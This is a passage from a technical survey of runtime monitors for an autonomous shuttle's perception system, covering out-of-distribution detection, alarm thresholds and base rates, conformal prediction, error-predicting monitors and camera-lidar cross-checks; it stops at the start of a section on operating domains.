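An object detector represents each candidate object as a list of features, perhaps 256 numbers long, just before it predicts the object's class. Objects of the same class, such as pedestrians or buses, tend to have similar lists. An object whose list is far from those of all the known classes may therefore be something new.

"Far" needs a definition, because some features vary much more than others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance. They run the training data through the finished network and compute the mean feature list μ_c for each class c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The novelty score of an input x with features f(x)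 is its squared distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An object 2 units from the pedestrian mean along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1. An object 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because known objects hardly ever differ that much in the second feature. The two objects would be equally unusual if measured by straight-line distance.

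The object detector needs no retraining, and the calculation adds little processing per image. Lee and colleagues improved their results by combining several layers and by slightly altering each input before scoring it. However, altering the input requires extra passes through the network, and a moving car has limited time and computing power for them. Their method also makes it easy to add a class. If the shuttle's operator starts to label scooter riders separately, the makers can compute one new mean and update the covariance.

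The formula assumes that each class forms a single cloud of points and that all the clouds have the same shape. If people on foot and people in wheelchairs form two separate clouds, the pedestrian mean lies between them, and an unknown object that falls in the gap gets a low score.

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this assumption. The version from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scores an object by the distance from its feature list to the k-th closest list in the training data. Using the 50th closest instead of the closest, for example, prevents one mislabelled training object from making something strange look familiar, but a known class with fewer than 50 examples may then look novel. The object detector again stays as it is, but the car has to store and search the training features. A million objects with 256 features each, at four bytes per number,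 take up about one gigabyte. Developers can store a sample instead, but this reduces accuracy somewhat.

Box abstraction needs far less memory. (These boxes are ranges of feature values, not the boxes around objects in an image.) *Outside the Box* (2019) builds its monitor by running the trained network on labelled data and storing, for each class, the lowest and highest value of every feature among the correctly classified examples. If the detector later classifies something as a pedestrian and any of its features is outside the pedestrian range, the monitor raises an alarm. With 256 features and ten classes, it stores 5,120 numbers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considers more flexible shapes but uses boxes because they take little memory to store and little computation to build and check.

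A box can accept too many objects because it checks each feature separately. If two features are always both high or both low in the training data, the box still accepts an object with one high and the other low. Splitting each class into several smaller boxes reduces the problem. Like the other feature-based methods, this one does not require retraining the object detector.

### Scores from the output

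A classifier first gives each class a raw score, f_i, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these into values that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(f_i) / Σ_j e^(f_j)

The simplest output-based method treats an input as suspect if its maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this method as a baseline for later ones and warned that the probability is misleading on its own, because wrong predictions and unfamiliar images can also receive high values.

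Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a different calculation from the same raw scores, which they call the energy:

E(x) = −T log Σ_i e^(f_i/T)

T is a constant, usually 1, and log is the natural logarithm. Familiar inputs should have low energy and novel ones high energy.

Suppose a network gives an object raw scores of (6, 1, 0) for pedestrian, cyclist and car. The exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, and sum to 407.1. The top softmax probability is 403.4/407.1 = 0.991, and the energy is −log 407.1, or about −6.0. A second object has raw scores of (16, 11, 10). Each score is ten higher, which multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by e^10, so the probability is still 0.991, but the energy falls to about −16.0. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, while energy also depends on their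 overall level. A detector that raises an alarm when the energy is above −10 would flag the first object and accept the second.

The overall level is useful because ordinary training tends to lower the energy of the training examples. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave one familiar image a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. In the same experiments, however, softmax was better than energy at separating photographs of textures from familiar images.

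Both scores take almost no computation and work on a trained network, although Liu and colleagues also describe a version that retrains the network with examples of outliers. Many object detectors don't use softmax and instead convert each class's raw score f separately to 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Unlike softmax, this preserves the level of the raw score, but it pushes high scores so close to 1 that they are hard to tell apart. Raw scores of 6 and 16 become 0.998 and 0.9999999, so the raw scores are still better for detecting novelty.

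Neither score helps detect an unknown object that closely resembles a known class. If the wheels and axles of the overturned trailer give it a high raw score for "lorry", its softmax probability will be high and its energy low, as they would be for an upright lorry.

### Whole images and single objects

The shuttle must detect both unfamiliar scenes and unfamiliar objects in familiar scenes. A single score per image suits the first task. *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation* (Ranjbar, Hornauer et al., 2022) trains a separate network for it by treating every training image as its own class, which makes the network place similar-looking images close together. The method then fits a probability distribution to the training images and scores a new image by how improbable it is. It needs no labels, and the same monitor can serve several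 driving functions, but the car must run an extra network. Such a monitor can flag a street transformed by a carnival but may well miss a car tyre in the road.

Developers can apply the feature and output methods to single objects by scoring each box separately. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) run the novelty detector after the object detector has dropped its low-scoring and duplicate boxes. The novelty detector takes the raw class scores and features of each remaining box and computes softmax, energy, Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores as before. The object detector's design can limit the choice of method. The researchers could test only output methods on YOLOv8, a popular single-stage detector, because they could find no set of features that belonged to one box only.

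Two well-known methods, VOS and SAFE, were designed for boxes from the start. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) fits a bell-shaped distribution to the box features of each class. It draws artificial outliers from the low-probability edges of these distributions and trains the detector to separate them from real objects by their energy. This requires retraining the detector, but *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on VOS, reports that it remains accurate on the known classes. SAFE leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small extra network, which takes features from layers that are highly sensitive to unusual inputs and learns to distinguish normal objects from artificially perturbed ones.

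VOS and SAFE can score only the boxes that the object detector has already drawn. If the detector treats a sofa as background, there is no box to score. The usual benchmark, which was published with VOS, does not reveal this problem, because it tests whether wrong boxes receive worse scores than correct ones and leaves out unknown objects without a box. When Montoya and colleagues checked the benchmark using a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100K, the detector drew no boxes in 59 per cent of the images in one test set. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar images also contained people, a class the detector had been trained on.

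Montoya and colleagues removed such images and counted how many of the labelled unknown objects each method found. For detectors trained on BDD100K, methods that used only the output correctly identified about 3 per cent, and methods that used features about 9 per cent. The test images were everyday photographs instead of street scenes, and a lower confidence threshold would have left more boxes to score, so these figures do not estimate performance on a real road. But they are too low to justify relying on per-box scores alone to find debris.

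Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem on street images in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They trained VOS on nuImages, a driving dataset, and tested it on RoadObstacle, a set of images of objects lying on the road. VOS found 16 of the 557 objects, or 2.9 per cent. An ordinary detector trained on the same data found 142 when they counted any box around an object as a success, whatever class the detector assigned to it.

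One method trains the object detector to draw boxes around unknown objects. An image generator adds objects such as chairs, lamps and printers to street scenes. A second network checks that each object has appeared and fits a box around it, and the detector then learns "unknown object" as an extra class. The method requires retraining the detector but adds no extra network to the car. One version found 474 of the 557 objects in the RoadObstacle dataset but also drew 471 false boxes. On LostAndFound, a dataset of small objects on German roads, it found 65 per cent of the objects, but two out of three of its boxes were wrong.

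Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the detector had only memorised the painted objects. They removed the 20 kinds that also occur in the test images, and this version lost at most 1.5 points of average precision. Detection of known classes became slightly worse, with average precision falling by 0.9 points for pedestrians and 3.5 for bicycles. The loss for bicycles matters for a city shuttle because it will encounter bicycles far more often than objects such as printers.

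### Scoring every pixel

Road-anomaly segmentation computes a novelty score for every pixel, using a network that assigns each pixel a class. An unknown object therefore gets a score even if an object detector would have drawn no box around it. The score can still be low, for instance if the network confidently labels a trailer's pixels "truck".

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes the main test sets. One part of Fishyscapes, called Static, has objects pasted into street images, and another has images from LostAndFound. RoadAnomaly21, part of the benchmark SegmentMeIfYouCan, contains real images of things outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. The usual measure is average precision over pixels. It favours methods that find large objects, since a cow close to the camera covers more pixels than a dozen distant bricks.

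*OoDDINO* (2025) compares older and newer methods on Fishyscapes:

| Method | Average precision, Static | Average precision, Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 27.4 | 56.6 |
| RPL, the method OoDDINO starts from | 92.5 | 70.6 |
| OoDDINO | 95.3 | 93.1 |

Simple scores perform clearly worse than methods designed for road scenes. OoDDINO also wrongly flags only 0.06 per cent of the normal pixels on Lost & Found when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones. In an image as large as the shuttle's, that would still be about 1,200 pixels, enough to form a small false obstacle if they were next to each other.

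Novelty detectors can score lidar points in the same way. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives each point a score and groups neighbouring high-scoring points into objects. Its average precision on the validation scenes of Spotting the Unexpected was 74.2 per cent, about eleven times the previous best, which suggests that earlier methods hardly worked on this task. Average precision improved modestly on SemanticKITTI, which was not designed for testing novelty detection.

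If the car already runs a segmentation network, scoring each pixel by softmax or energy takes little extra computation. Otherwise, the makers have to add a segmentation network. Many of the stronger methods also require retraining, often with artificial outliers, or an additional network.

### Comparing images with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images and their captions. They turn an image or a piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that an image and a fitting description have similar embeddings. A novelty detector can use these embeddings to compare a region of an image with the names of the known classes. If the region's embedding is not similar to that of "road", "car", "pedestrian" or any other known class, the region probably shows something new.

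*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies CLIP to road anomalies without retraining. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, it improved average precision by 50 points over Maskomaly, the closest earlier method that needs no retraining. The two methods performed about equally on the anomaly images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, which show large, conspicuous objects. Adding text prompts for unfamiliar objects raised average precision on Lost & Found to 75.0, but naming particular hazards helps only with those that someone has anticipated.

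*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds language features to an existing anomaly segmentation network, Mask2Anomaly. On the Lost & Found validation images, average precision rose from 46.0 to 69.5. This result can't be reliably ranked against the 75.0 above or OoDDINO's 93.1, because the papers include different methods in their comparisons and may not use the same images. The gain over the same network without language features is better evidence that those features help.

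Embeddings can also represent a whole scene. *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (Greer and Trivedi, 2024) clusters the CLIP embeddings of driving images and treats images that fit no cluster as novel. It then generates a text description of how a novel scene differs from the rest, which could help an engineer understand an alarm. The method assumes that a person could put the important differences into words.

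It also has trouble with small details. One difficult case in Greer (2024), *Towards Safe, Human-Centered Autonomous Driving*, is a set of nearly identical images in which any pedestrians are far away. Running a model of this size on every frame takes a lot of computation. The shuttle could run it about once a second to judge the scene, since scenes change slowly, but would need a faster method to detect an object that falls off a van.

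### Why no learned representation comes with a guarantee

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that all these methods need a representation that separates the unknown from the known. Given such a representation, he argues, existing statistical methods can detect novelty. But nobody can guarantee that a learned representation will separate things that were absent from its training data, so nobody can prove that a car is safe in an open world.

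Suppose a network f gives an ordinary road surface x and an unfamiliar obstacle x′ the same features, so that f(x) = f(x′). Any score computed from those features is then also the same for both, so replacing Mahalanobis distance with nearest neighbours, or softmax with energy, cannot separate them. Training a network only to distinguish cars, pedestrians and bicycles encourages this problem, because keeping details that don't help with that task doesn't reduce the training error.

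Dietterich suggests using representations that capture as much of the known variation in the environment as possible. He considers vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad collections of images, the best current way to do this. A model trained on images of sofas, cows and mattresses is more likely to give them features different from those of a road, even if none of them occur in the shuttle's own data. The shuttle's makers would still fit the novelty score to their own recordings, because sofas appear in the foundation model's training data but not in their object detector's.

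The recent results with CLIP fit this suggestion, but they do not test the objection, because a benchmark contains only unknown objects that somebody has found, photographed and labelled. Good benchmark results are a reason to use a novelty detector, and to prefer one representation over another, but they cannot rule out an obstacle that the representation fails to distinguish from the road. Dietterich wants developers to state such assumptions openly and measure progress by how far they can reduce them. He also wants them to keep looking for anomalies and near misses after the cars are in service, and to change the design in response.

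### Choosing what to label next

A novelty detector can help with that work even when the car is parked. Suppose ten shuttles each drive for eight hours a day and record ten images per second. They produce 2.88 million images a day, and the makers can perhaps afford to have 2,000 of them labelled. Most of the rest show the same junctions in the same light. Greer and Trivedi ask when further recordings of the same intersection stop being useful for training, and propose using novelty to choose which recordings people should label for the next round. This is a form of active learning, in which the system's current state determines what data it learns from next.

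The main alternative is to pick the images the object detector is least certain about. Greer and Trivedi point out that uncertainty depends on the task, so an image that is useful for detecting objects may be redundant for predicting their paths. A novelty score for the whole scene doesn't depend on any one task, so it is a reasonable choice when several networks will share the labels, though not necessarily the best one for each network. It is less suitable when there are few labels. Greer and Trivedi cite research showing that typical examples help most at that stage, and that unusual ones become more valuable once the training set is larger.

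In his thesis, Greer applies language embeddings to the nuScenes dataset. His method, VisLED, has one mode for finding new kinds of scene and another for finding useful examples of the known classes. He compares both with random selection, which rarely picks bicycles and motorcycles because the dataset contains few of them. VisLED's benefit was clearest for trucks.

Selecting data is easier than raising alarms on the road. The software can run overnight on a large computer, and a false alarm wastes a few seconds of an annotator's time instead of stopping a shuttle full of passengers. The developers need only a ranking, with no alarm threshold. The top 2,000 images might all show the same carnival float or the same smear on a lens, so the developers should take a few images from each cluster to get more variety.

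Selecting images by novelty alone would never pick out the missed woman in the grey coat, because she looks like thousands of people in the training set. The makers therefore need a second source of images, such as cases where the camera and the lidar disagree. They also have to refit the novelty detector after each round of training. Once the training set includes overturned trailers, an overturned trailer should no longer raise an alarm, provided the object detector has learned to find it.

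## Setting the novelty alarm and checking that it predicts errors

Most published results on novelty detectors report how well the score separates novel inputs from familiar ones across all thresholds, without choosing a threshold for the alarm. A detector can do very well on this measure even if almost all the alarms it raises on the shuttle are false. Even a true alarm may be of little use, because the object detector may have processed the novel image correctly.

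### How a good score becomes a bad alarm

At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of novel inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Engineers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, then report the area under it (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For example, if two novel images score 9 and 6 and three familiar images score 7, 3 and 2, the novel image scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

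The other common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection. The tester sets the threshold so that 95 per cent of the novel test inputs raise an alarm, then measures the share of familiar inputs that also raise one. In some papers, the tester instead sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of the good inputs, then reports the share of bad ones it accepts. The two figures have similar names, so readers may need to check which one a paper reports.

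The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common novel inputs are, which neither the AUROC nor the false-alarm rate reflects. At ten images per second, the shuttle's camera records 36,000 images an hour. Suppose 0.1 per cent of them, or 36, show something novel. A detector that catches 95 per cent of these with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent gives about 34 true alarms and 1,800 false ones an hour. Under 2 per cent of its alarms are true, and a false one sounds every two seconds on average.

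If π is the share of novel inputs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If 0.1 per cent of images are novel, the false-alarm rate f must fall to about 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be true. If 1 per cent were novel, 16 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be true. The makers therefore need at least a rough estimate of π, the share of images that are novel, for the streets where their cars drive.

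These detectors have nearly the same AUROC. If the scores of novel and familiar images follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is 0.99 for the detector with 1,800 false alarms an hour and 0.9996 for the one whose alarms are true half the time. The latter still gives about 34 false alarms an hour. To cut this to one in an eight-hour day, the shuttle would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0003 per cent, which is too low to measure on a test set of a few thousand images.

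### Choosing a threshold before knowing the threat

A high AUROC means a good threshold may exist, but the makers have to find it before they know what the shuttle will encounter. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, examined how much this matters. They built 24 monitors by combining three datasets of small photographs, two networks and four of the scores described earlier: Mahalanobis distance, box abstraction, softmax and energy. They tested each monitor against nine threats, including unknown classes, blur and adversarial attacks, and measured how well it rejected the network's wrong predictions.

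Tuning on ordinary images together with examples of the threat used in the test gave the best thresholds. Real developers rarely have such examples, and would normally add any they had to the training data. Tuning with the other eight threats instead did not solve this problem. Dang and colleagues conclude that developers who don't know the threat should tune on ordinary images alone.

The measure that developers optimise when setting the threshold also matters. When Dang and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the threshold rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. The geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of correct predictions accepted worked better. This measure ignores how common errors are, which kept it stable in their experiments but is a drawback on the road, where the detector with 1,800 false alarms an hour would still score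 √(0.95 × 0.95) = 0.95. The shuttle's makers would do better to decide how many false alarms an hour they can tolerate, find the threshold that achieves this on their own recordings, and report how many known novel objects the detector still detects.

### Waiting for several frames

The makers can also have the shuttle react only when several consecutive frames, for example three, exceed the threshold. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent, and the shuttle would react falsely four or five times an hour instead of 1,800 times. It would also miss some novel objects that are in view only briefly, since the chance of detecting an object in three frames in a row would be 0.95³, or 86 per cent.

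But successive frames are not independent. A bus in an unfamiliar colour scheme looks just as unfamiliar a tenth of a second later. If a false alarm in one frame has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next, the 1,800 false alarms form about 180 episodes averaging ten frames each, and 81 per cent of the episodes last at least three frames. The rule then reduces false reactions from 180 to about 146. Requiring alarms to persist removes those caused by momentary noise, such as a flash of reflected sun, but few of those caused by unfamiliar objects that stay in view, such as the bus.

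Object detectors show a similar dependence between frames. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) first assumes that a detector finds an object with the same probability p in every frame. The average delay is then 1/p − 1 frames, or one frame if p is 0.5. The measured delays of a real detector roughly followed this model except among the longest delays, as one would expect if some objects are hard to detect in frame after frame.

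The shuttle also keeps moving while the monitor waits for more frames. At 30 km/h, it travels 1.7 metres in the 0.2 seconds between the first and third frames. Under a ten-frame rule, it would travel 7.5 metres, more than half its stopping distance. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case with a stopped car ahead. The software stops tracking the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. A monitor that waited for ten frames would use up most of those fourteen frames.

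The novelty detector can also take several frames at once. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng et al., 2021) applies an autoencoder to optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, and extends its input to six steps. At 25 frames per second, six steps cover 240 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.3 metres. In tests on a dataset not used for training, precision at a 95 per cent detection rate almost doubled for two types of novelty.

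Counting frames also treats a barely suspicious frame like a very suspicious one. Methods for quickest change detection add up the evidence instead. The classic version, CUSUM, keeps a running total

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(g(x_t) / f(x_t)))

where x_t is the score at frame t, and f and g are the probability densities of scores for familiar and novel inputs. One very unusual frame can push the total past the threshold at once, while mildly unusual frames need longer. The makers can estimate f from ordinary recordings, but they have to guess g. The plain formula also treats frames as independent, so correlated frames make the total grow too fast.

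*Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) uses this theory to find objects as early as possible for a set limit on false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) applies it to errors in predicting road users' paths. It models these errors as switching between hidden states, to account for their dependence over time, and evaluates monitors by their detection delay and the mean time between false alarms. These measures are more useful to an operator than AUROC, which cannot properly evaluate a detector that has to respond while the video is still running, as *A Modular and Unified Framework for Detecting and Localizing Video Anomalies* (2021) also argues.

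### Novel inputs and wrong outputs

So far, an alarm has counted as true when the input was novel. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should instead detect wrong outputs, because its purpose is to stop them from reaching the rest of the system. Novelty is only a stand-in for error. An alarm for the oddly coloured bus discards a good output, and even a perfect novelty detector raises no alarm when the object detector misses the woman in the grey coat, because she is not novel.

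Guérin and colleagues add that nobody can say exactly where novelty begins. When they brightened test photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on the originals to 80 per cent at twice the brightness, 55 per cent at three times and 38 per cent at four times. A tester has to decide which of these sets counts as novel, and the decision changes the novelty detector's score. It is usually much easier to tell whether the network named the object in a photograph correctly.

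Their main experiment simulates a perfect novelty detector by using the test labels to reject every novel image and accept every familiar one. They ran it on 54 combinations of network, familiar dataset and novel dataset. When the novel images showed unknown classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93 per cent of the network's errors in the median case. The rest were errors on familiar images. The detector did worse when the novel images had changes of appearance or adversarial attacks, and in those cases it also rejected many correct predictions.

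They also compared six real monitors by both standards and got different rankings. Box abstraction, for example, caught the largest share of the network's errors but did not stand out at catching novel images. A developer who chose by novelty results could therefore pick the wrong monitor. Building the box monitor without the training images that the network misclassifies raised its average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision unchanged at 0.68.

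These experiments used small photographs with one object each, and the figure of 93 per cent depends on how many novel images the test sets contain. The problem is probably worse on the road, where novel images are rarer. Suppose that in an hour the shuttle's object detector fails on all 36 novel images and on 1 per cent of the familiar ones, or about 360 images. A perfect novelty detector would then catch only 9 per cent of the errors.

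Novelty scores can still do well when judged by errors. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) used Mahalanobis distance to reject doubtful pixels from three segmentation networks and measured the error in the remaining pixels. The error fell sharply, even on datasets the networks had not been trained on, but the rejected pixels were left without a class. One of the paper's example requirements is that at least half the pixels keep their class, which would leave a planner with large gaps in the scene.

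A good reply to Guérin and colleagues is that testers can count errors only on inputs that someone has collected and labelled. If the shuttle's makers have never tested the object detector on overturned trailers, they don't know its error rate on such inputs. The detector may draw a correct box around this trailer, but nobody had grounds to expect that, and it may fail on the next one if that trailer lies at another angle. A precautionary alarm is therefore justified even if the output turns out to be right, for the same reason that the shuttle stays off the road even on a clear night.

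The base rate limits how often the shuttle can take such precautions. They make most sense when the alarm's threshold is high, so that only inputs clearly different from anything tested trigger it. A later survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), still recommends judging monitors by the errors they catch, but separately for each threat that a safety analysis identifies, including novel objects. For the shuttle, that means testing the alarm on trailers and sofas as well as on ordinary pedestrians that the detector misses, and reporting the results separately.

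### Networks that predict missed objects

An error monitor can learn from the object detector's past mistakes. Developers run the finished detector on labelled images and mark each image as "error" if the detector missed at least one object. They then train a small network to predict this mark from the detector's internal features. The images should not come from the detector's training set, because the detector makes unusually few mistakes there.

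*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that warns when the object detector YOLOv8 has missed a person. It compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a vision foundation model. Two small networks turn the two sets of features into vectors of 64 numbers. They are trained so that the vectors point in similar directions when YOLOv8 has found everyone in the image and in different directions when it has missed someone. Two random vectors of this length are almost always far from parallel, so the monitor should also follow the precautionary principle and give a warning when neither network can interpret the input.

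On everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, the monitor predicted misses with an AUROC of 0.93, while three novelty detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.54, little better than guessing. YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of the people across all the images, and 84.5 per cent of those in the images the monitor accepted at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The comparison favours the monitor because the novelty detectors were not trained on examples of misses. But a simpler network trained on the same examples as the monitor, with only DINO's features, raised the share of people found to just 69.1 per cent, so combining the two sets of features clearly helped. On photographs of bad weather, the monitor raised the share by less, from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent.

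A gate like this can raise recall by rejecting crowded images, where the detector is more likely to miss an object. That works for a photo collection, but the shuttle can't skip a crowded street. Running DINO beside the object detector also takes considerable computing power.

Results on driving images are weaker. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) presents a monitor that combines features from several layers of a camera-based detector, and tests it with two detectors on the driving datasets KITTI and BDD100K. AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, and the monitor missed between 3 and 21 per cent of the images on which the detector made errors. The lowest miss rate, 3 per cent, came with the lowest AUROC, 0.72. The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates, but if the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor in that test would have raised an alarm on about 85 per cent of the images without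 detector errors.

Incomplete labels limit these monitors. Some of the false alarms Keser and Knoll examined on KITTI came from images with incomplete human labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) checked 600 KITTI images and found that the original labels missed 41.5 per cent of the objects. If the annotators and the object detector both overlook a distant cyclist, the image counts as error-free, and the monitor is trained to treat such images as safe.

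*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) provides the most informative recent result for driving. It monitors a CenterPoint lidar detector on nuScenes without changing the detector. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to each side. A box within 3 metres of the true position counts as a detection, even with a confidence score as low as 0.1. Even by this generous standard, the detector missed at least one road user in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or 15.25 per cent.

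For every feature channel in two of CenterPoint's layers, the monitor computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. This reduces each frame to 1,920 numbers. A small network then takes the numbers from the current frame and the three before it, which span 1.5 seconds, and outputs the probability of a miss. It runs in 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract the features.

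| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence score, inverted | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Confidence scores did worse than guessing at predicting misses. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest score in the frame. Using four frames instead of one helped a little, and because the two versions were otherwise the same, the gain came from the earlier frames. A variant that predicted misses half a second ahead did about as well as one for the current frame, though this may only mean that misses tend to last.

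At 95 per cent detection, the best monitor would flag about 870 of the 918 frames with a miss and about 3,900 of the 5,101 without one. Only 18 per cent of its alarms would be true, against 15 per cent for flagging frames at random. At 50 per cent detection, the false-alarm rate falls to 23.9 per cent and 27 per cent of the alarms are true. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as an alarm on its own. Under this definition of a miss, even a perfect monitor would raise an alarm in about one frame in seven, so the shuttle's makers would also need a narrower definition, such as a person missed inside the stopping distance.

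### Ensembles and dropout

Developers can also estimate uncertainty without training a network on past mistakes, by using an ensemble. This is a group of object detectors, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If four of them draw a box around a woman at the kerb and the one used to steer the shuttle does not, the disagreement suggests that it missed her.

The average score can hide disagreement between networks. Suppose two networks both give an object a score of 0.5 for "pedestrian", and two others give it 0.95 and 0.05. The average is 0.5 in each case, but the first pair both score the image as ambiguous, while the second pair has learned different things from the training data. More training images of such objects would probably help the second pair more than the first.

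An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computing power as one. Dropout can approximate an ensemble with a single network. It randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step. If the software keeps doing this on the road and runs the network perhaps twenty times per image, the spread of the outputs indicates uncertainty. This saves memory but not time, unless the developers restrict dropout to the last few layers.

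For object detection, the software also has to match the boxes that different runs draw around the same object. A more serious weakness is that all the networks are trained on the same images. If those images include no pedestrians in carnival costumes, the networks may all miss one, and their agreement can then be mistaken for confidence.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can turn almost any novelty score into an alarm with a provable limit on its rate of false alarms. To limit that rate to α, the makers collect n familiar images and sort their novelty scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and a limit of 5 per cent, that is the 950th score. The score of another familiar image then has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the network and however the scores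 are distributed. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 images, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score.

The guarantee assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have appeared in any order. Images drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. The calibration images should come from separate scenes, because consecutive video frames are not exchangeable. A change of season or a new camera also breaks the assumption.

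The guarantee is also an average over all images, so a limit of 5 per cent allows a much higher false-alarm rate on wet streets if the rate on dry ones is low. It covers only false alarms, because the calculation used no novel images. The overturned trailer may still score below the threshold.

A related method, conformal risk control, can limit the share of pedestrians that the object detector misses. It lowers the detector's confidence threshold until the average miss rate on the calibration scenes is slightly below the chosen limit. If the detector draws no box for some people, there may be no threshold that achieves this, and the method then cannot meet the limit. Its guarantee again holds on average for scenes exchangeable with the calibration scenes, so it is weakest for unfamiliar scenes.

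### Checks over time and between sensors

Other error monitors check for contradictions in the detector's output. A pedestrian detected for two seconds cannot vanish in the middle of the road, and a car cannot turn into a bicycle. Dario and colleagues describe an existing monitor that checks for these disappearances and label changes, and for boxes with an abnormal size or position. These checks need little computing power, and an engineer can understand every alarm. But they only work if the detector has found the object at least once, so they would miss the woman in the grey coat if the detector never drew a box around her.

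A second sensor can reveal a person the first one missed. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares the lists of objects found by separate camera and lidar detectors. The monitor calculates a zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and braking ability, discards objects outside it, and raises an alarm if the two lists differ by more than set limits. Restricting the check to this zone avoids alarms about distant objects that only one sensor can detect. The two sensors record at different times, so the software must also account for how far objects move between recordings.

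Aslam and colleagues tested their monitor only on a model car in a laboratory, in a few planned scenarios, and reported no error rates. The approach also needs a separate processing path for each sensor. When the camera and lidar object lists differ, the monitor can't determine whether the camera missed a person or the lidar detected a cloud of exhaust. If both detectors miss the person, the lists match and the monitor raises no alarm.

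## Detecting when the car leaves its operating domain

The shuttle's makers describe its operating domain as mapped city streets in daylight, without heavy rain or fog. Software cannot check most of this description, because no instrument measures whether rain is "heavy". Before building a domain detector, the makers have to define each condition as a limit on a quantity that an instrument can measure accurately enough.

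### Putting numbers on the domain

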